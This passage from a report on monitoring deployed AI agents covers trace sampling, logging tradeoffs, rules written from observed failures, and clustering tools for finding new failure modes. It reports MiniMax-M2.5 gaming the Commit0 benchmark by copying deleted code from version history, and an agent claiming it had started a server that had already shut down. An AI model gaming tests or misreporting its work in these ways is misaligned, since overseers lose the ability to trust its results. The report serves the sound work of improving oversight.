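A random 5% sample would contain only about 15 failures, so this method gives engineers seven times as many to study. But the stored traces are no longer typical. Their failure rate is 10.5%, while the true rate is about 1.5%.

The operator can correct for this by counting each ordinary trace 39 times, because it stands for 39 runs. The estimate is 100 + 5 × 39 = 295 failures. This method is right on average, but its standard error is about 86, compared with about 75 for a plain random sample of the same size, because each of the five ordinary failures adds 39 to the estimate. The correction works only if the software stores the probability of keeping each trace along with the trace.

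Tail sampling is most useful for failures that already show up in the telemetry, but it makes silent failures harder to find. A run with a wrong price looks ordinary, so its chance of being stored drops from 5% to 2.6%, and finding the first example takes about 20 days instead of ten.

The bias can also affect monitors calibrated on the stored runs. Of the 895 healthy runs in storage, 400 (45%) are unusual, compared with 2% of all healthy runs. If the operator sets a threshold that 5% of the stored healthy runs exceed, and these are all unusual ones, only about 0.2% of healthy runs will exceed it in use. The threshold is then much higher than the operator intended, so the monitor will raise fewer false alarms but miss more failures. Calibration data should come from the random part of the sample, or carry the same weights.

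None of this has to affect live detection, because a monitor can read every run as it happens, before the software discards most of the traces. Sampling then limits only what people can investigate later. OpenTelemetry also allows for a program that uploads message content to separate storage, and recommends running it whether or not the sampler keeps the span, so the content of a failing run can survive even if its trace is discarded.

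### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) surveys such problems. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Two people sorted the participants' comments, taken from near-verbatim notes, by type of monitoring and type of difficulty.

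They identified fragmented logging as one of the barriers. An agent's model, tools and database may run on different computers, and no single log covers them all. One paper they cite adds that communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every agent in a large system at the same instant. Companies that build, host and supply parts of a system each have only partial information about it. Some runs never enter a company's logs, because employees use AI services through personal accounts.

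Sampling makes fragmentation worse. If an agent's operator and the company that runs its tools each keep a random 5% of traces and choose independently, they keep both halves of only 0.25% of runs. In the system with 20,000 runs a day, it would take about 200 days on average to get the first complete record of a failure that occurs twice a day. The two companies can avoid this by sharing the decision about which runs to keep.

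Participants said another barrier was the lack of reliable ground truth for measuring performance. One of the papers notes that correct labels for live systems often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. Gurram's study showed how much incorrect labels can mislead. Logging matters here because nobody can label an old run whose content is gone.

Participants also struggled to detect drift and asked how to tell when a model has become stale. They lacked agreed baselines and thresholds, and some declines become visible only over long periods, so detecting them requires keeping logs for longer. A first step is to compare a system's current inputs with its earlier ones, but a record that omits the content of those inputs allows only a crude comparison. For example, if customers switch from asking about prices to asking about refunds, the token counts may barely change.

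The NIST survey is good evidence that practitioners run into these problems, but it doesn't measure how common or how harmful they are. The participants were not a random sample, and their comments are anonymous. Relatively few comments or papers concerned operational monitoring, the category that includes fragmented logs, so there is less evidence about it than about, for example, how people interact with AI systems.

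### How much to log

The main argument for recording content is that the limit on what monitors can detect can't rise without more evidence. Content also speeds up diagnosis. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules kept its engineers from seeing many of the conversations they needed to reproduce faults. Recorded content also lets people apply new checks to old runs. Gurram could re-score thousands of traces only because they still contained the agents' tool calls and answers.

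OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default because the content is often large and sensitive. Recording it can lead to high storage costs, conflict with regulations, and put users' data in systems whose access rules were meant for operational data.

Storage needs can grow quickly because the field for input messages holds the whole chat history sent to the model on each call. If an agent makes 20 model calls and its conversation grows by 1,000 tokens per call, the 20 spans together contain 210,000 tokens of input, although only 20,000 are distinct. At four bytes per token, 20,000 such runs a day would produce about 17 gigabytes. Storing each message once would reduce that to 1.6 gigabytes.

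Long messages may also exceed a monitoring product's size limits. OpenTelemetry allows software to shorten them, but the part removed may contain evidence the monitor needs.

Privacy is a harder objection. Customers tell agents about their health, money and families, and may not expect an engineer to read what they say. According to a paper that Rao and colleagues cite, companies may be unable to share activity logs legally without consent, and their privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Automatic redaction only partly helps. In another study they cite, of sexually explicit conversations with chatbots, detectors of personal information mostly missed the sensitive material.

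Leaving out the content doesn't make a record anonymous, however. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user. A company that drops content to protect privacy still has to secure the rest of the record.

Fuller logs are also a security risk. An agent's tool results may include passwords, customer records and internal documents that the company normally keeps in separate systems with separate permissions. If a log copies them all into one place, an intruder needs to break into only that log to get them. The log may also let every engineer who can open the monitoring dashboard see data they otherwise could not.

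OpenTelemetry describes two ways to record content once an operator opts in. The first puts the content on the spans, which suits test systems and others where volume is manageable and the storage meets any applicable privacy rules. The second keeps the content in a separate store with its own access controls and puts only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the second for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data. A separate store works well for limiting access, but the operator still holds the data and has to decide how long to keep it.

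Operators can record some kinds of content and leave out others. The conventions have separate fields for a tool's arguments and result, so a shop could record the prices its tools return without recording customers' messages. Tool data is often less personal than conversation, and a program needs it to check a total or a payment. The case for keeping it seems strong when an action moves money or deletes data. Data from a tool that looks up medical records would need stricter treatment.

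Another option is to run a check while the content is still in memory and store only the verdict. For the water filter, the software could compare the quoted price with the tool's result and a second price list, then record whether all three matched. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions include standard fields for a verdict's score, label and explanation, though another program has to do the evaluation. The explanation would have to be written carefully, since it could repeat the sensitive text.

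A stored verdict can preserve much of the evidence while exposing little private data, but it covers only the checks that existed when the agent ran. If the shop later discovers that its agent has been quoting prices in the wrong currency, it can't tell from a stored verdict of "prices matched" which customers received the wrong quote.

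## Turning newly observed failures into new checks

Agents keep failing in ways that no existing check covers, so operators have to keep writing new checks. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) tested whether rules written from observed failures make an agent more reliable. They ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 87 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands. The agent used three versions of GPT-5.6, which are Luna, Terra and Sol in ascending order of price and success rate. Agarwal and Jain co-founded the company that develops the software behind the rules, so they have a financial interest in the results, but they published the rules and the outcome of every attempt.

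### From a dead server to a rule

One task is to write a small server that stores values and returns them on request. In a run without rules, the agent wrote the server, started it, stored the number 42 and read it back. It reported that it had started the server, then ended its session. The server shut down with the session, so the benchmark's test program had nothing to connect to. A monitor reading the trace would have seen a successful test just before the end.

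Agarwal and Jain wrote a rule for this failure that fires only if two conditions hold:

- **Task.** The description asks for a server or similar program that stays reachable.
- **Actions.** The agent has started such a program and tries to finish, but it hasn't both detached the program from its session and tested it with a separate, later command.

The rule then gives the agent another turn, with an instruction to restart the server in a new session and test it again. In a run with the rule, the agent did this, and the server passed all seven benchmark tests.

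Getting the conditions right took several attempts. An earlier version treated any Python or Node script as a server and fired in 82 of 178 runs. Another rule, meant for exact text replacement, matched a phrase meaning "one per line" and fired on a chess task.

To find failures worth a rule, Agarwal and Jain ran each task twice without rules. With each model, the agent solved 16 to 19 of the 87 tasks in only one of the two attempts, which shows that it could solve them, but not reliably. They studied those failures, along with others in which the agent had clearly skipped a step. They excluded failures that came from a lack of ability or showed no visible warning sign before the end. They grouped the rest by mechanism and wrote conditions that weren't specific to any task. After 13 earlier configurations, they settled on 11 rules for Terra. One of them blocks the agent from opening a damaged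 database until it has made a full copy, because opening the file can destroy the data it needs to recover.

### What the rules changed

Any interruption might help an agent, whatever the message says, so Agarwal and Jain compared the rules with a sham version that fired at the same moments but gave only general advice to review the work. Two more groups received a general instruction on nearly every run. All five groups attempted 14 tasks that the rules cover and 16 that they don't, twice each.

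| What the agent received | Took the corrective step | Passed, covered tasks | Passed, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 of 24 | 11 of 28 | 20 of 32 |
| The rules | 22 of 24 | 17 of 28 | 21 of 32 |
| Sham rules | 13 of 24 | 10 of 28 | 19 of 32 |
| "Verify your work" | 14 of 24 | 11 of 28 | 16 of 32 |
| "Reconsider your solution" | 12 of 24 | 12 of 28 | 18 of 32 |

On the covered tasks, the real rules beat the sham rules by 25 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 46), but a second test gave a p-value of 0.061, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The counts of corrective steps are more convincing, because the sham rules fired about as often but barely changed what the agent did. Even when the agent took the right step, it passed only 12 of 22 attempts.

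Agarwal and Jain used the 16 other tasks to check for unwanted side effects. The rules never fired on them, and the success rate hardly changed. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the 16 tasks came from the development set, and they had already checked which task descriptions in that set would trigger the rules. A new task with unfamiliar wording could still trigger a rule by mistake.

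The gains did not extend to failures the rules weren't written for. Across all 87 tasks, Terra passed 112 of 174 attempts without the rules and 123 with them. Ten of the 11 extra passes came from the 14 covered tasks. On the other 73 tasks, passes rose from 102 to 103.

Agarwal and Jain also tested the rules on the tasks they had used to develop them, so, as they acknowledge, the trial doesn't show whether the rules would prevent the same kinds of failure on new tasks. The server rule did work with the other two models. On seven server tasks, it raised Sol's passes from 7 of 21 attempts to 19, and Luna's from 11 to 19.

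Broader rules cost more. Terra's rules fired on 15 of the 87 tasks and raised the total cost by 0.9%, while Sol's rules, a different and broader set, fired on 81 tasks and raised it by 48%. The share of tasks that Sol solved on both attempts rose from 64% to 74%, but some of the extra spending went on tasks it would have solved anyway.

### Finding failures that nobody has listed

Agarwal and Jain had a test program that showed which runs had failed. An operator of a live system usually doesn't, and may not know what to look for. One solution is to group similar behaviour and look for groups that have grown. Anthropic's Clio applied grouping to conversations in 2024, using a language model to summarise them and software to cluster the summaries. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, adapted the idea to agents:

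1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, giving what the agent did and its likely reason. It leaves out details such as file names, so that similar actions in different projects look alike.
2. Software places the summaries on a map, with similar ones close together.
3. It compares two or more sets of runs, such as those of a new model and those of older models, and highlights the areas where one set has unusually many actions.
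4. A person reads a few actions from the highlighted areas and decides whether they are a problem.

This method highlighted a cluster of actions by MiniMax-M2.5 on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code. The model was copying the deleted code from the project's version history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50% to 19%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

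A judge model might have missed this trick. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an example of it from another benchmark, the model described the action as routine. It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the issue.

In three test cases, a reviewer who followed Hodoscope's suggested order would have reached a confirmed problem within about four actions, compared with 6, 91 and 29 actions when reading at random. All three cases contained a problem, and the counts cover only the set of runs where it occurred, so these figures don't show how long a reviewer might search when nothing is wrong. In the case where random reading took 91 actions, a reviewer using Hodoscope would have needed 62 on average without its comparison between sets of runs and 4 with it.

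The method has trouble with failures that are equally common in every set. For example, an operator who compares this week with last week won't see a fault that was just as common in both. The method also has trouble with failures too rare to form a visible cluster.

A group of transcripts can also reveal a fault outside the agent. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, helps people search and cluster agent transcripts. *Introducing Docent* reports that Docent revealed that software packages were missing from the InterCode benchmark's test environment. Adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, with no change to the model.

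Reading every run with a language model is expensive. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report from the company Rival, describes a cheaper system. It clusters every step by a numerical representation of its text and uses a language model only to name the clusters from small samples. The system adds new runs to the existing clusters, but Dar warns that agents' behaviour may drift until the old categories no longer fit.

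### The cost of false leads

Some groups will grow by chance. Suppose an operator sorts 10,000 runs a day into 500 groups of about 20 and investigates every group whose growth would occur by chance on only 1% of days. About five groups a day will qualify even if nothing has changed. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 100 minutes a day.

The operator could divide the 1% threshold by 500 to reduce false leads to about one every 100 days. But a group that averages 20 runs a day would then need 42 runs in a day, instead of 32, for the operator to flag it. If a new failure added 15 runs a day to that group, the operator would notice it on about 14% of days, compared with 72% at the 1% threshold.

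A better compromise is to keep the 1% level but investigate only groups that qualify two days in a row. This produces about one false lead every 20 days and still has about a 50% chance of revealing the new failure in any given pair of consecutive days.

A person has to decide which groups describe a failure by the agent, because no statistical threshold removes groups that grow for harmless reasons, such as a holiday sale that brings more questions about delivery. *OmicsBench* (2026), which clustered the failures of agents doing biological data analysis, set aside three clusters because they did not describe a failure by the agents.

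### Fixed lists of failure modes

Operators can also start from a published list of failure modes. The best known, MAST, covers systems in which several agents work together (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*). Experts studied 150 traces and defined 14 modes, such as repeating a step or failing to ask for clarification. They agreed closely (kappa of 0.88), and the accompanying dataset contains more than 1,600 labelled traces.

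A list like this saves work and lets teams compare results, but a failure mode on it may not make a good alarm. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) counted MAST's failure modes in failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so an alarm for repetition would go off in most successful runs. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, so it would make a much better alarm.

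Lists also go out of date when agents work in new settings. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep private information instead of sharing a workspace. Three of MAST's modes did not arise there, and some failures had no counterpart in MAST. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises teams to build their first list from their own system's traces.

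Software can do much of this. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels behaviour in batches of runs and merges the labels into categories. It stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing new. On three sets of runs that experts had already studied, it recovered 74% to 91% of the experts' failure types. It also found types the experts had missed, such as announcing a change of plan and never making it. Between 11% and 40% of its categories had no match in the experts' lists, and some of those may be false leads.

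Stopping a review of failed runs when new categories become scarce works for common failures but not for rare ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. Samples of 50 runs contained all the broad categories and 81% of the detailed types. Finding 95% of the detailed types took 500 runs, and finding 99% took 2,000. If a type accounts for one failed run in 1,000, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of missing it.

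### Which step caused the failure?

A rule has to act before the damage occurs, so its author needs to know where a run went wrong. *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (2025) found that in about 40% of failures caused by a language model or agent, the cause was somewhere other than where the failure appeared.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can find the cause of a failure. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The researchers then tested three ways of using GPT-4o to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. The table gives averages over two kinds of system, with and without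 access to the correct answer.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Reads one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly narrows the record by half | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The often-quoted figures of 53.5% and 14.2% come from different methods, and 14.2% is only slightly better than guessing. The models were more useful in aggregate. On the only hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. That could help a team decide which agent to work on first, but not where in a run a new rule should act.

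GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better, as GPT-5 did at tracing data-pipeline faults in the DataTrace study. Still, *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different judge models attributed the same failures to different causes. People don't always agree either. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), all three trained annotators chose exactly the same point in the run in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%.

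Agarwal and Jain's approach makes the search easier. When an agent solves a task once and fails it once, a person can compare the two runs and look for where they diverge.

### The life of a check

None of these studies follows a check from the first failure to its removal, but together they suggest a cycle of seven steps:

1. **Find the failure.** It may come from a complaint, a review of runs that raised no alarm, or an unusual group.
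2. **Label it by its mechanism.** Two runs that both time out may need different repairs, as *Self-Harness* (2026) points out. *ProbeAgent* (2026) accepts a description only if it fits every failure in a group and none of the most similar failures outside it.
3. **Write the check.** Dar suggests that a coding agent can read a recent bug fix and write a check for the same bug.
4. **Run it on old traces.** It should flag the known failures and few healthy runs. This works only if the traces contain the evidence that the check needs.
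5. **Watch without acting.** The check runs on live traffic and logs what it would have done, while a person reads a sample of its decisions.
6. **Enforce it.** The check can now alert someone, instruct the agent or block an action.
7. **Retire it** when it no longer prevents failures, or when it causes more trouble than it saves.

Step 4 takes little effort and can prevent embarrassing mistakes. Replaying old runs would immediately expose a server rule that fires in nearly half of them. This step also matters when the new check is an example added to a judge model's instructions. Zhong and colleagues gave four judges six examples of cheating that they had found with Hodoscope. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68. But GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, caught only 58% of the cheating, down from 86%, at the same 5% false-alarm rate. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the examples drew its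 attention away from other kinds of cheating.

Replays should also compare a check with random flagging. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) derived rules automatically from patterns such as an agent going in circles. On one dataset, 86% of the runs the rules flagged were failures, but so many runs failed that flagging the same number at random would have been right about 84% of the time.

How strict a check should be in step 6 depends on what happens when it raises an alarm. At a strict setting, a monitor in *Automata from Agent Traces* raised no false alarms but caught only 11% of failures. That setting may suit a monitor that automatically resets the agent. At a looser setting, it caught 85% of failures, and 86% of its alarms were correct. This may be good enough for a monitor that alerts a person.

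It is hard to know when to retire a rule, because one that never fires may be broken or may guard against a failure that no longer happens. Introducing a deliberate fault, as Wu did, can show which is true. If the rule still fires, the operator can switch it off in a random half of the runs it covers and compare the results. If the rule still raised the success rate from 39% to 61%, as in Agarwal and Jain's trial, a comparison with about 80 runs in each half would detect the difference four times out of five. For a rule that prevents irreversible damage, this comparison is safe only in a test environment. The comparison is worth repeating when the model changes, since the new model may no longer make the old mistake.

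### Rules that pile up and arrive late

One objection to this approach is that the checks accumulate. Suppose a team adds two checks a week, and each raises a false alarm in 0.1% of healthy runs. After a year there are 104 checks, and if their false alarms are independent, about 10% of healthy runs will set off at least one. If the team removes each check after six months, the figure levels off at about 5%. Removing old checks helps, but the team also needs a limit on the combined false alarm rate, because each new check will look harmless by itself.

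The other objection is that a check always comes after the failure it addresses. Wu's audits, for instance, prevented none of the failures they were tested against. How much this matters depends on how often a failure recurs. If one happens twice a day and the team needs two weeks to find it and deploy a check, 28 cases get through, but a perfect check would prevent the other 702 that year. If a failure happens once a year, the check is useless for the first year and may be obsolete by the second. For rare but serious failures, an operator is better off restricting what the agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve large payments.

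The lag is also shorter for checks that test a result than for those that look for a known mistake. Agarwal and Jain's rule looks for particular commands that start and detach a server. A program that tried to connect to the server after the agent's session had ended would catch the same failure, as well as a wrong port, a crash or a cause that nobody has seen yet. Dubey's checks on totals worked on new tasks and with a new model for the same reason. But such checks require someone to define a correct result in advance, which nobody can do for many of the open-ended jobs people give agents.
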